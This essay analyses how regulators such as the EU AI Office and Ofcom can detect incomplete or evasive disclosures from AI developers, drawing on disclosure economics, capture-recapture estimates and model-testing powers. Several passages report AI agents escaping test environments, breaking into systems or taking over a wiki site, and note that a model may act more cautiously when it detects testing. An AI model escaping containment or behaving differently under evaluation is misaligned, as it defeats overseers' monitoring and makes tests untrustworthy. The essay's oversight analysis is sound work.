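Economists have studied withheld information for more than forty years, mostly by asking what a buyer should conclude when a seller leaves something out. Their models show when the buyer should infer bad news from an omission and when a firm can hide bad news by leaving it out. A regulator has powers that a buyer lacks, but it faces much the same question when a firm leaves an answer blank.

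### Why silence should not pay

If buyers can verify what a seller tells them and assume the worst about anything he leaves out, every seller except the worst will disclose. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrates this with a box that holds up to 100 apples. A seller who says it contains "at least six" must have exactly six, because with seven he could have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result and suggested that the seller and buyer could also be a regulated firm and a regulator.

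In an invented case, five AI developers have monitoring that catches 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10% of agents' escapes from test environments. The regulator knows the five figures but not which developer has which, and each developer wants the regulator to think as well of its monitoring as possible. If all five stay silent, the regulator can only expect each to catch the average, 50%, so the best two gain by answering. Their answers lower the average for the other three to 30%, which gives the developer at 50% a reason to answer too.

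| Developers still silent | What officials expect of each | Who gains by answering |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, 70%, 50%, 30%, 10% | 50% | The developers at 90% and 70% |
| 50%, 30%, 10% | 30% | The developer at 50% |
| 30%, 10% | 20% | The developer at 30% |
| 10% | 10% | Nobody |

Economists call this unravelling. Each developer can work out in advance where it leads, so four answer at once rather than one after another. The fifth gains nothing by staying silent, because officials now know its figure anyway.

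The result depends on the strong assumptions that sellers cannot lie, buyers can check every claim at no cost, and disclosure costs the seller nothing. Buyers must also know that the seller has the information, and must draw the right conclusion from its silence. Milgrom acknowledges that his version takes verification to an extreme, because the buyer can in effect confirm the statement "I have reported everything I know". A regulator can rarely confirm that an AI developer has reported everything it knows.

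Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the facts. The seller may then report only the most favourable ones. If a developer had run 20 safety tests and officials had time to study five, it would send its five best results. Careful officials would realise that the other 15 results were no better than the worst of those five, but they could not tell how much worse they were. Officials could avoid this by choosing the five tests themselves.

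### When a firm may have nothing to report

Unravelling can stop if the firm might not have the information. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, examined why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts even when releasing it would not change the firm's future earnings. One reason is that outsiders cannot be sure what managers know. In *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988), investors cannot tell whether silent managers know nothing or have bad news, so only some of the information comes out.

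*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives an example in which product tests are sometimes inconclusive. A seller announces a good result but keeps quiet about a bad one, and buyers who hear nothing may think the test was inconclusive.

In another invented case, a regulator asks 100 developers for the result of a particular safety test. Sixty have run the test, and 18 of them got a bad result. The 42 with good results report them. The 18 with bad results leave the question blank, as do the 40 that never ran the test. So 18 of the 58 blanks, or about 31%, come from developers with bad results. An official who assumed that every blank hid a bad result would be wrong about the other 40.

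As testing becomes more common, a blank is more likely to mean a bad result. If 90% of the developers had run the test, with the same share of bad results, 27 of the 37 blanks (73%) would come from developers with bad results.

The 31% is the chance that a developer is hiding a result, not the chance that its model is unsafe. If the untested models would fail at the same rate as the tested ones, another 12 developers have a model that would fail the test and don't know it. In that case, 30 of the 58 blanks, or 52%, come from developers whose models have failed the test or would fail it.

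The regulator can separate untested developers from those withholding bad results by requiring the untested ones to say so, with a penalty if they don't. Once those 40 have declared, the regulator can infer that the remaining 18 blanks are bad results. A developer with a bad result can still claim that it never ran the test, but a single log or former employee could disprove that. The FTC's chatbot order similarly requires a company to list, within 14 days, the questions it cannot answer.

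If declaring "not tested" has no consequences, a developer that expects a bad result can avoid reporting one by not running the test. The AI Act limits this by requiring providers of the most advanced models to carry out adversarial testing. But a provider that has done none would admit a possible breach by declaring "not tested", so it too has a reason to leave the question blank.

Higher penalties may also lead firms to disclose less. Dye (2017), in *Optimal Disclosure When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, modelled a seller who must pay damages if buyers later discover that he withheld an estimate of an asset's value. In the model, the seller disclosed less often when damages were higher or discovery was more likely. One possible reason is that buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset the seller has said little about. Fining a developer for a poor answer does not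 compensate anyone in this way, so the result is a weak argument against fines.

### Experiments with silence and complexity

People are often less suspicious of silence than the readers in the models. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News*, tested this in a laboratory game where a sender had private information and a receiver had to judge it. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough of silence. Senders' expectations about receivers were accurate on average, and those who expected receivers to be trusting withheld more.

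In *Complex Disclosure*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2018) ran an experiment in which senders could not stay silent. In each round the researchers paired participants at random and gave the sender a whole number from 1 to 10. The sender had to report the number truthfully but could choose how complicated to make the report. A sender with a 3 could show the receiver a single 3, or as many as 20 numbers that added up to 3. The receiver wanted to guess the number accurately, while the sender wanted the guess to be as high as possible.

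More than half of senders' reports contained more than five numbers to add up. As the rounds went on, senders increasingly gave simple reports when the true number was 8 or more and complicated ones, with at least 15 numbers to add up, when it was 3 or less. For true numbers in between, they gave such complicated reports about a third of the time. Complicating low and middling numbers helped senders because receivers guessed too high. Senders who complicated a high number generally did worse as a result, so a firm with a good record has reason to report it plainly.

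In the games where senders could stay silent, repeated feedback eventually moved them towards full disclosure. In the games where they could only complicate their reports, they kept doing so and receivers kept making mistakes, even though both players learned the true number after each round. A regulator that makes firms answer every question may therefore get complicated answers instead of blank ones.

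The reason for the receivers' mistakes is less clear. In the 2018 draft, Jin and colleagues reported that receivers knew senders used complexity to hide bad news but were overconfident in their ability to add up the numbers. The published abstract of *Complex Disclosure* leaves open the possibility that they were instead naive about the senders' strategy. Training that warns officials about evasive answers would help naive readers, but overconfident readers already expect evasion and need help with the calculations.

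The experiment also leaves out many difficulties of a real request. Every sender knew the answer and could report it at no cost and without legal risk.

### Motives outside the models

Legal liability gives firms a reason to be vague even with a regulator they trust. If a developer tells officials it knew in March that its agents could leave their test environment, it will find it harder to argue in a lawsuit that it could not have foreseen an escape in July, so its lawyers may prefer the narrowest answer they can defend.

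A firm may also fear enforcement, since a full answer to the AI Office can reveal a breach of the AI Act. The Commission sent follow-up questions to OpenAI and Anthropic after both had disclosed escapes, which may have added to that fear.

The wish to protect trade secrets explains some gaps better than others. Dye's *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* defines information as proprietary if disclosing it reduces the present value of the firm's cash flows. A training method fits that definition if a competitor could copy it. The number of times an agent escaped is much less useful to a competitor, although disclosing it could still drive customers away. A developer might reasonably fear that either would leak, or that a rival's outside advisers would see it in the Commission's file.

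Security concerns are strongest for detailed descriptions of a firm's defences. A reply that explained who can copy a model's weights and how the controls work would help a thief, and a regulator holding ten such replies would be a valuable target. Those concerns would justify sending the details through a safer channel, but they would not explain why a developer left out the date of its last security review.

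Some complete answers take a lot of work. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three break-ins. At five minutes per run, a person would have needed about 11,750 hours, or roughly seven years of full-time work. Software can do much of this, but a smaller developer without good tools might search only a sample and hope that the regulator doesn't ask how it arrived at the total.

Firms also watch their rivals. A developer that counts incidents broadly may look reckless beside one that counts them narrowly. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that, under some conditions, when hiding information is burdensome, one sender revealing more leads the others to reveal more too. When disclosure is burdensome instead, the others reveal less, and a reader can even be worse off with more senders. In a sector-wide request each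 developer mainly describes its own models, so the result applies best to shared subjects, such as an outside tester that several developers use. It still suggests that regulators should reduce the burden of answering as well as increase the consequences of concealment.

### Innocent causes

A firm may also give a poor answer because the question was poorly defined or because its records are scattered. The security team may hold the incident reports while an outside company holds the test transcripts, and nobody may have compared them before the regulator asked. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that some disclosures are complicated because there is a lot to report, so a long answer is not proof of evasion.

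An incomplete answer can also have both an innocent cause and a motive. A developer may find a question ambiguous and then choose the reading that makes the company look better. Officials can test for this by clarifying the question and asking it again. A prompt and full answer suggests that the original wording was at fault, while a new ambiguity in the second reply is harder to excuse.

The pattern of missing figures can also help officials judge whether a developer is concealing results. Suppose officials later obtain ten figures a developer had left out, and nine are unfavourable. If each missing figure were equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable, there would be only about a 1% chance of at least nine being unfavourable. This doesn't prove concealment, because a team that monitors its models badly may also keep bad records, but it is a much stronger reason for suspicion than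 a single missing figure.

### From buyers to regulators

A sceptical buyer can punish silence immediately by paying less, but a regulator's suspicion does not hurt a firm until officials act on it. A firm with excellent monitoring may also gain nothing by saying so, which can prevent unravelling from starting. Suppose the regulator investigates only developers whose monitoring it expects to catch fewer than 40% of escapes. If the five developers in the earlier example all stay silent, officials expect each to catch 50% of escapes and investigate none of them, so even the best developer has no reason to answer.

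The regulator could announce that it will investigate every blank. The developers at 90%, 70% and 50% would then answer to avoid an investigation, and those at 30% and 10% would face one either way. Officials would only have to treat a blank as a reason to look more closely. Treating it as proof of bad monitoring would be unfair to a developer that lacked the data.

The power to ask again also makes silence less useful to a firm. Grossman deliberately assumed that buyer and seller would never deal with each other again, which gives the seller the strongest reason to withhold. Developers deal with the same regulator for years, so a reputation for evasive answers could hurt them. But asking again takes time, as it did in the Bing case, and a developer that expects to release a new model within months may be content to wait.

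Because regulators write the questions, they can also limit how complicated the answers are. In 2015 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau introduced standard mortgage disclosure forms that fix both content and format, as Jin and colleagues describe. Asking AI developers for one line per incident would similarly make it harder for them to hide an escape in a long narrative.

Expertise does not reliably protect readers from complicated disclosures. Jin and colleagues note that in some accounting scandals, including Enron's, the company had disclosed its practices in thousands of pages that few readers could understand. They also cite a theoretical model in which firms, sometimes even good ones, complicate the information they give to an expert certifier.

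*Complex disclosures can backfire, even for sophisticated investors* (University of South Florida, 2026) summarises research suggesting that experienced investors may rationally ignore complicated disclosures. Their choice depends on what they expect other investors to do, so the research applies only weakly to a regulator working alone.

Officials can also look for evidence outside a firm's reply. The American Accounting Association (2017) reported an experiment with 203 people. Those who read less readable company disclosures relied more on outside information, which partly offset the effect of the unclear writing. Those who read clear disclosures risked relying on them too much. An official may likewise check a confusing reply carefully but accept a clear one that leaves out just as much.

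The greatest weakness of the comparison may be that participants in the complexity experiment learned the true number within each round. A regulator may find out only months later, from a journalist or a former employee, that an answer was incomplete, or may never find out. An official could therefore read hundreds of replies without getting much better at recognising the incomplete ones.

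## Checking whether an answer is complete and true

An official can do some checks in an afternoon using only the reply, while others need a team of engineers with access to the model. A regulator with limited staff can run the quick checks on every reply and keep the others for replies that look doubtful or concern the most serious risks.

Different answers need different checks. Suppose a developer reports that its agents left their test environments three times in 2026, that outside experts tested its newest model for ten days before release, and that the model refuses 99% of requests for help with writing malware. Officials could test the refusal rate by sending the model such requests, but they would need other ways to check the first two claims.

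### Reading the replies

The easiest check is for an official to go through the question and mark each part as answered, missing with a reason, or missing without one. If the regulator asked for the number of escapes in each quarter of a year for each of five models, the reply should contain 20 figures. If the developer wrote only "three", the official can send the question back the same day.

In Britain, Ofcom expects companies to check their own answers before they reply. Under its *Online Safety Information Powers Guidance* (2025), a recipient should answer every sub-part of every question. If it lacks some of the information, it should explain why and describe the searches it made. Established businesses should also have a suitably senior manager sign off the reply. If an answer is incomplete or inaccurate, Ofcom will take any failure to check it into account when considering enforcement.

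A simple check for completeness can find many gaps. In 2025 Ofcom requested and received 104 records of the risk assessments that online services must carry out, according to its *Online Safety Risk Assessments* (2025). In 69 of them, the service had not named the person responsible, as the law firm Slaughter and May notes. An official with a checklist could have found those gaps in minutes. Ofcom also found too little evidence behind some of the risk ratings, especially the low ones, but someone had to read the assessments to see that. A completeness check will not catch false figures either. A developer that enters 20 figures adding up to three will pass, even if the true total is six.

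Officials can next look for contradictions within the reply, and between the reply and what the developer has published. The developer might report three escapes in one answer and four in another, or claim ten days of outside testing when its public safety report says a week. Officials can also check the arithmetic. A claim that staff reviewed 97% of 20 alerts must be wrong, because 19 alerts would be 95% and 20 would be 100%. But a contradiction doesn't show which statement is wrong, and the reply and the public report won't contradict each other if the developer prepared both from the same faulty records.

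Comparing recipients takes longer, because officials have to wait for every reply and put the figures on a common basis. It is most revealing when two firms describe the same thing. Anthropic's three break-ins all happened in tests involving the outside company Irregular. If another developer had used the same test environments and reported no escapes, officials would have good reason to ask how it had searched its records. But officials will not notice an error that every recipient makes. If no developer looks for escapes outside its cybersecurity tests, the totals will all be low and will seem to confirm one another.

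### Documents and outside records

Documents written at the time show what people at the firm knew before the regulator asked. To check the ten days of outside testing, officials could request the contract, the access logs and the testers' report. These might show that the testers had an account for ten days but it worked for only four. Minutes and messages are also among the best evidence of internal decisions, such as why a firm released a model after a poor test result, though some of the reasons may never have been written down.

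Officials can reduce the amount they have to read by checking a random sample of answers. Suppose a developer has answered 200 factual questions and 20 of the answers are wrong. An official who picks 20 answers at random and asks for the documents behind them has about an 89% chance of finding at least one error. If only one answer is wrong, the chance is 10%. Because a random sample can detect general carelessness but is likely to miss a single false statement, officials should always check the most important answers as well.

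Evidence from outside the firm is harder to gather, but the firm has less control over it. Officials can look at incident reports, ask affected organisations for their server logs, obtain test transcripts from evaluators, and follow up what whistleblowers and journalists have found. OpenAI, for example, did not confirm that its agents had taken over a German wiki site until Reuters revealed it. But an organisation may notice an intrusion without realising that an AI agent was responsible, and a whistleblower may have seen only part of what happened.

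Two of Ofcom's online safety cases show how outside evidence can cast doubt on a company's account. In the first, Snap submitted an assessment of the risk of illegal content on its service. Ofcom read it alongside other evidence, which it has not described publicly, and concluded that the assessment did not accurately represent the risks. According to Ofcom's *Our approach to online safety supervision and compliance* (2026), Ofcom had grounds for enforcement but gave Snap a final opportunity to address the problem instead of opening an investigation.

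TikTok and YouTube maintained that their feeds were already safe for children. Ofcom (2026) compared this claim with a survey in which, among secondary-school children who had seen harmful content, 53% recalled seeing it on TikTok and 36% on YouTube. The survey is a good reason to question the companies' claim, although it relied on children's memories, and children are likely to name a service more often if they use it more.

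### Estimating how many incidents are missing

An outside record can also help officials estimate how many incidents nobody has listed. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from counting wild animals. Researchers catch and mark some fish, release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

In a hypothetical case, a developer lists 40 incidents, an outside record lists 20, and 10 incidents appear in both. The developer has listed half of the incidents in the outside record. If it has also listed half of the incidents missing from that record, its 40 incidents are half of a total of 80. The formula multiplies the lengths of the two lists and divides by the overlap: 40 × 20 / 10 = 80. The two lists contain 50 different incidents, so an estimated 30 are missing from both.

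The estimate assumes that the lists are independent, meaning an incident in the outside record is as likely as any other to be on the developer's list. This is doubtful for AI incidents. Both the developer and outsiders will probably notice if an agent crashes another company's website, and both may miss it if the agent quietly reads a few files. In the table below, everyone finds conspicuous incidents more easily than quiet ones. The lists and the overlap are the same size as before, but the true number of incidents is 140.

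| | Conspicuous incidents | Quiet incidents | All incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the developer's list | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| In the outside record | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| In both | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Estimate from the formula | 20 | 120 | 80 |
| True number | 20 | 120 | 140 |

The conspicuous incidents increase the overlap, and dividing by a larger overlap gives a smaller total. The estimate of 80 is therefore too low, and the developer's list holds only 29% of the incidents rather than the half that the estimate implies. Officials could correct this by applying the formula to each group separately, as in the first two columns, but real incidents rarely divide so neatly.

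Press coverage can create the same problem. If the outside record consisted entirely of news reports based on the developer's own announcements, all 20 incidents would be on the developer's list. The formula would then give a total of 40, as if nothing were missing.

The estimate can also be too high. The overlap is smaller if a whistleblower reports only the incidents that a company left out, or if officials fail to see that two entries with different dates describe the same escape. If officials missed two of the ten matches, the estimate would rise from 80 to 100.

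Researchers have used the method on workplace injuries, which employers and workers often fail to report. *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries among precarious and non-precarious workers in Sweden* (Kreshpaj, Bodin and colleagues, 2021) compared 2013 records from the national register, to which employers must report, with those of an insurance company, to which workers report directly. The register held 70,063 injuries and the insurer's records 44,075, with 31,189 in both. The researchers counted two reports about the same person as one injury if their dates were within seven days of each other.

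The formula gives a total of about 99,000 injuries from these figures, with about 16,000 (16%) in neither source. The paper gives 13,522 missing injuries, apparently because it applies the percentages of missing injuries to the recorded injuries instead of the estimated total.

The gaps were largest for minor injuries. An estimated 18.1% of injuries that led to no hospital or specialist care were missing, compared with 3.4% of those that put the worker in hospital. Under-reporting was also higher among people in insecure, poorly paid jobs (22.6%) than among those in standard employment (15.0%). Workers in insecure jobs may fear losing them if they report an injury. If that fear keeps them from telling either the employer or the insurer, the sources are not independent and the true gaps are larger. The researchers adjusted for age, sex and country of birth to make the assumption of independence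 more plausible, but this changed the results little.

A Norwegian study of deaths at work, *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, compared the method with a fuller count. Estimates from two registration systems did not differ, within statistical uncertainty, from the number of cases researchers found by searching four systems. This is encouraging, but a death at work is much harder to overlook than an agent's escape, and some deaths may have been missing from all four systems. The study also found weaknesses in how the registers used definitions, especially of the word "accident", and AI regulators would have the same trouble with "incident".

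An estimate of 80 gives a regulator good reason to ask the developer how it searched for incidents. It would be weak evidence for a fine, because it does not identify any incident that the developer left out.

### Sworn answers and interviews

A regulator can also hold individuals responsible for what the firm has said. The FTC's chatbot order required a company official to swear to the reply, which adds no work for the regulator and gives that person a reason to check it. Questioning people in person takes more work, since the regulator's staff need to know the documents well enough to notice when an answer is inconsistent with them.

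Ofcom can require interviews once it has opened an investigation. According to its guidance, it can call a company's officers and employees, including former ones who held such a position at the relevant time, even if they live outside Britain. Someone who fails to attend and answer questions may be committing a criminal offence.

Interviews are most useful for finding out who knew something and when. In the disputed case of the German wiki site, an investigator could separately question the OpenAI employees involved and compare the dates they give with the company's messages.

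However, witnesses can only tell a regulator what they know, so an interview would probably not have uncovered Anthropic's break-ins before the company searched its own records.

### Testing the model under Article 92

Testing the model is usually the most expensive check. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has had the power to do this under Article 92 of the AI Act, but it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the EU's member states. It may test a model to assess whether the provider is complying with the Act if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also test the most advanced models to investigate their systemic risks, particularly after a formal alert from the scientific panel.

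The completeness screen is legally useful under the first ground because an official who has recorded every gap in a reply can show why the AI Office needs to look at the model itself. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls the power to request information the foundation of the enforcement system, because the office cannot judge compliance without reliable facts.

Article 92 does not define "insufficient". If a reply was complete but officials had good reason to doubt it, a provider might argue that the officials had all the information they asked for. The better reading is that figures are insufficient for assessing compliance if officials cannot trust them. For the most advanced models, the AI Office could avoid this dispute by relying on the second ground, which does not depend on an earlier reply.

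The European Commission's Regulation 2026/1755 sets out what access the Commission can require. Each kind would help evaluators check something different.

| Access | What evaluators could check with it |
|---|---|
| Programming interface (API) | How the model responds to requests, including which ones it refuses |
| Source code | How the developer's filters and monitoring are supposed to work |
| Model weights | What the model can do when evaluators run or retrain it without its usual safeguards |
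| The infrastructure that hosts the model | Who can reach the weights and how well the developer protects them |
| The state of the system during use | What instructions the model is working under, and how it behaves when evaluators change them |

The Commission can go further and require every level of access that the provider gives its own employees. In response to the Commission's March 2026 draft of the rules, the business association AI & Partners objected that this standard would vary from one provider to another, according to PPC Land (2026). The association wanted to limit access to what was necessary and proportionate. The final regulation keeps employee-level access but requires it to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". The association also complained that providers had no way to contest the terms before they had to comply, and the final regulation adds no procedure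 for this.

Several of the rules prevent a provider from formally complying while making a proper test impossible. The Commission can set a deadline and a minimum speed for access. To send 100,000 requests, evaluators would need more than 11 days if the provider allowed one every ten seconds, but less than an hour and a half if it allowed 20 a second.

The Commission can also require a provider to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do, to the extent necessary to protect the evaluation. From those logs, the provider could see the test questions and train the model to answer them. But without them, the provider would find it harder to detect an intruder who had stolen an evaluator's password. The regulation addresses part of this risk by requiring the Commission to assess outside experts' security arrangements before appointing them.

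The Commission may use its own staff or appoint independent experts. It can choose experts through an open call, from a standing list based on such a call, or under EU procurement rules, and it can appoint members of the scientific panel directly. To judge an expert's independence, it must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources shared with an AI company. It must also consider the expert's earlier work for the Commission and any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare any interests and stay independent throughout their appointment.

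These rules could exclude some of the most experienced testers, because developers hire them. A company such as Irregular would have to disclose its work for Anthropic even if the Commission wanted it to evaluate a different developer's model. Under the regulation, the Commission must take such contracts into account, but they do not automatically disqualify an expert. A provider can object to an expert in writing, but the Commission may end the appointment on that basis only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert fails to meet the Act's criteria. This high threshold makes it hard for a provider to delay an evaluation by objecting to one expert after another.

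Evaluators can check answers about what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. If a developer claims that its model refuses 99% of requests for help with malware, they could first rerun the developer's own test to check the figure. They could then write 1,000 new requests. If the rerun confirmed the figure but the model helped with 150 of the new requests, it would be refusing only 85% of them, and the original figure would be accurate but unrepresentative. Evaluators must test the version that the answer was about, since the developer may have improved its filters in the meantime. A model may also behave more cautiously if it detects that it is being tested.

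A test of the model cannot show how many agents escaped last year, how long outside experts spent on their work or why a manager approved a release. It can sometimes make an answer about the past look implausible. If an agent escaped twice in 1,000 runs in a faithful copy of the developer's test environment, a report of no escapes in five million runs would be hard to believe, but officials would still need the logs to prove it false. Access to the developer's infrastructure might bring evaluators close to those logs, but a provider could argue that Article 92 is about the model and that officials should request incident records under Article 91.

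The Commission does not appear to have announced any evaluation under Article 92 by early December 2026.

### Ofcom's expert reports and remote tests

Ofcom can require a regulated online service to run a test and report the results. According to its guidance, it can supply the test data or tell the company what the data should contain. For example, it could provide 1,000 examples of one kind of illegal content and ask how many the service's filters detected. It may protect the data with a password to keep the test credible.

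Officials can also watch the test as it happens, usually by screen sharing on a video call. The company's employees run the test, and Ofcom cannot control the service. Ofcom must give at least seven days' notice, which is long enough for a company to change its filters, so officials would also need to ask for a record of recent changes. They can watch remotely even if the company has no premises in the United Kingdom, whereas during an audit or an inspection without a warrant they can watch tests only on equipment at premises there.

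If Ofcom lacks the expertise to judge a technical answer, it can obtain a "skilled person's report". Ofcom either appoints an outside expert or has the company appoint one whom Ofcom approves. It can do this to examine a possible breach, or to understand the risk of one and how to reduce it. The company's employees, former employees and relevant contractors must give the expert any help the expert reasonably requires, and the company pays. Ofcom allows a company to consider cost when choosing an expert, so it has to make sure that the cheapest candidate is also competent and independent. Ofcom must obtain such a report before it can order a service to deal with terrorist or child abuse content under section 121 of the Online Safety Act.

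Ofcom originally expected to reserve these powers for more serious or complex cases. In May 2026, after sending Meta, TikTok and YouTube binding requests about harmful content, it said it was exploring an expert audit and remote inspection to "independently verify" what the companies had told it. The law firm Linklaters saw this as a sign that Ofcom was more willing to use its stronger powers.

On 16 July, Ofcom opened an investigation into TikTok, after Ofcom's new report on age checks had raised doubts about software that infers users' ages. The report drew on information from 32 services (Miah and Littlewood, 2026, *Online Safety*). Ofcom thought that models like TikTok's might in some cases have failed to identify "a significant proportion of children" (Dayanc, 2026, *UK regulator investigates TikTok over child safety concerns*).

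Ofcom does not appear to have published a case in which it used a skilled person's report or remote viewing to check a platform's answers. Its August 2026 account of its work lists skilled persons' reports among its tools but gives no example. That month, its researchers began using a simpler method, studying Instagram, Facebook, X and Telegram through Ofcom's own accounts and devices, according to Ofcom's *Transparency notice* (2026). This was general research, but a regulator could use the same method to check an answer about a released chatbot. It needs little cooperation from the company, although researchers see only what a user can see.

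### Independent audits and the staff they need

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that independent experts should routinely audit the companies that build the most advanced AI systems. The auditors would assess a developer's systems and practices against relevant standards and verify its claims about safety and security. A developer could do well on one and badly on the other. For example, it might truthfully claim ten days of outside testing when the standard requires thirty.

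For both tasks, auditors would need deep and secure access to non-public information. The paper considers such work particularly important for the most capable systems, because they are so new that people understand their risks least. A regulator could compare an audit report with the developer's reply, and might then need fewer tests of its own. But if developers choose and pay their auditors, an auditor who reports too many problems may lose the next contract. The EU's rules on experts' independence would be a reasonable starting point for dealing with this.

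Regulators differ greatly in how many people they have for this work. Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, told MPs in October 2026 that online safety had brought in 450 new people (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). The AI Office had about 40 people working on AI safety shortly before its powers began. But Ofcom is responsible for more than 100,000 companies, while the AI Office sent its first safety questions to about ten. Many of the staff at both regulators write rules and guidance instead of checking answers.

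Suppose, as a rough example with invented figures, that for each developer two officials spend a week reading and comparing the reply, three spend four weeks on documents and outside records, and five experts spend twelve weeks testing the model. That is 74 person-weeks of work, 60 of them spent testing the model. Checking ten developers would take 740 person-weeks, or more than 16 people for a year if each works 45 weeks.

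If the regulator tested only two of the ten models, the total would fall to 260 weeks of work, or about six people for a year. It could choose one model because the developer's reply looked doubtful and the other at random, so that no developer could be sure of avoiding a test by sending a tidy reply.

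## Making firms complete their answers

The easiest way for a regulator to fill gaps in a reply is to send the firm a letter listing what is missing. X Corp, which runs the social network X, answered an eSafety transparency notice about child sexual abuse material on 29 March 2023. eSafety wrote to the company about the gaps eight days later, and X Corp supplied the missing answers on 5 May. These dates come from *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp (Civil Penalty)* (2026), the judgment in which Justice Michael Wheelahan fined the company A$650,000 for the same gaps, three years after eSafety had received the answers.

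### From a letter to a prosecution

A clarifying question works well when a firm has misread the request or overlooked a record. If the next reply is also vague, the regulator can send a second request that defines the disputed term, period or list of companies. Officials should repeat the original question and quote the inadequate part of the reply, so that the firm cannot treat the follow-up as a new question with its own deadline.

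If a firm's answer is incomplete, some regulators can adopt a binding decision requiring the missing information, as the European Commission did with Microsoft over Bing. Requests under Article 91 of the AI Act already bind the recipient, so the Commission does not need a separate decision for model providers.

Naming a firm publicly takes little effort and puts pressure on a company that depends on its customers' trust, but it has less effect on one whose reputation is already poor. A formal warning is another mild measure. Information Age's *X to pay $750,000 over Australian child safety failures* reports that Google fell short in eSafety's 2023 round of notices and received only a warning, while eSafety took X Corp to court over more serious alleged failings.

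A daily penalty grows until the firm answers, so it suits cases where a firm is silent or late. It does little about a false answer that looks complete, because officials don't know anything is wrong. A fixed fine can punish a false answer even after the firm has corrected it.

A regulator can also ask a court to order the firm to answer. A firm that ignores the order risks further penalties for contempt of court. Criminal liability is the strongest measure because it can apply to individual employees as well as the company. Prosecutors must meet a higher standard of proof than regulators do in a civil case, and often have to show that someone knew an answer was false. This makes prosecution most useful against deliberate lies and the destruction of records.

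Regulators do not have to take these steps in order. If a developer plans to release a model next month and will not describe its safety tests, sending a third letter would be a poor use of the time left before release.

### The ceilings

Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. The EUR 15 million figure sets the maximum only for firms with a turnover below EUR 500 million, because 3% of a larger turnover exceeds EUR 15 million.

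The same maximum fine applies to a faulty answer, a breach of the Act's main duties and a refusal to give evaluators access to a model. Older EU laws set a lower maximum for faulty answers. Under the Digital Services Act, for example, the Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of turnover for breaking its main duties but only up to 1% for a faulty answer.

Model providers that withhold information can be fined under Article 101 of the Act, up to a ceiling of 3% of turnover, though some accounts give 7%. INNOQ's online guide to the Act, *Article 100 — Penalties for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, gives "up to €30 million or 7%", but Article 100 covers fines on the EU's own institutions. The 7% ceiling is in Article 99, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII*, and applies to prohibited uses of AI such as social scoring. For a provider with a turnover of EUR 20 billion, the mistake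 would raise the maximum fine from EUR 600 million to EUR 1.4 billion.

The Act is less clear about daily penalties. Article 101 lists what the European Commission must consider when setting "the amount of the fine or periodic penalty payment", and the Commission's implementing regulation repeats the phrase in its rules on time limits. But Article 101 only gives the Commission the power to fine, and the implementing regulation does not add a power to impose daily penalties. The wording is probably left over from an earlier draft or another law. A provider that received a daily penalty for not answering a request would have a strong argument that the Commission had no power to impose it.

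The Commission can still consider how long a provider stayed silent when it sets a fine, so 200 days should cost more than 20, but the provider will not know how much more until the case ends. Under the Digital Services Act's maximum daily penalty of 5% of average daily turnover, a firm with an annual turnover of EUR 20 billion would pay about EUR 2.7 million for each day of delay, which its managers could much more easily weigh against the cost of answering.

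In the United States, a company that fails to file a report under section 6(b) may have to pay a set sum for each day of delay, starting 30 days after the FTC notifies it of the default. Congress set the sum at $100 in 1914, and inflation adjustments had raised it to $698 by 2025. A year of penalties at that rate would total about $255,000. The FTC's more serious threats are a court order, with contempt if the company disobeys, and criminal prosecution for wilful refusals and false statements. The FTC also depends on the courts to enforce civil investigative demands.

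Australian law is harder to interpret because it is unclear whether the maximum penalty applies to each day of a contravention or to the whole. eSafety gives the maximum for ignoring a transparency notice as A$825,000 a day, and The Nightly's *Elon Musk's X Corp loses court challenge* reported a daily figure of A$780,000 in 2024. But in May 2026 X Corp and eSafety agreed that the maximum for the company's 37-day contravention was A$687,500 in total, and the judge accepted this. If each day had counted separately, the maximum would have been about A$25.4 million. Because the two sides agreed, the judge did not have to decide whether the maximum applies daily.

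The Digital Duty of Care law will raise Australia's maximum fines. According to Lander & Rogers' *Australia's digital duty of care reforms*, the September draft set a maximum of 60,000 penalty units for breaching the duty of care and 6,000 for breaching the rules on transparency reports, with each unit worth A$364. *Australia's new digital law could cost Big Tech billions* (Goel, 2026) reports that companies that break the new law face fines of up to 5% of worldwide turnover or A$109.2 million, whichever is greater. The A$109.2 million is five times the value of 60,000 units, which fits the usual Australian practice of multiplying maximum penalties by five for companies. By the same calculation, the maximum for a faulty transparency report would be about A$10.9 million. Parliament amended the bill, so this is only an estimate, but it suggests that the widely reported 5% applies to unsafe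 services and not to poor answers.

The older maximum penalty still applies because the new duty has not yet taken effect. The parts of the law already in force increase penalties for ignoring removal notices, according to Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties*. Another 2026 law widened eSafety's powers to gather information and raised maximum penalties to A$99 million, but only for the ban on social media accounts for under-16s, according to Biometric Update's *Australia expands eSafety powers, doubles penalties in platform accountability push*.

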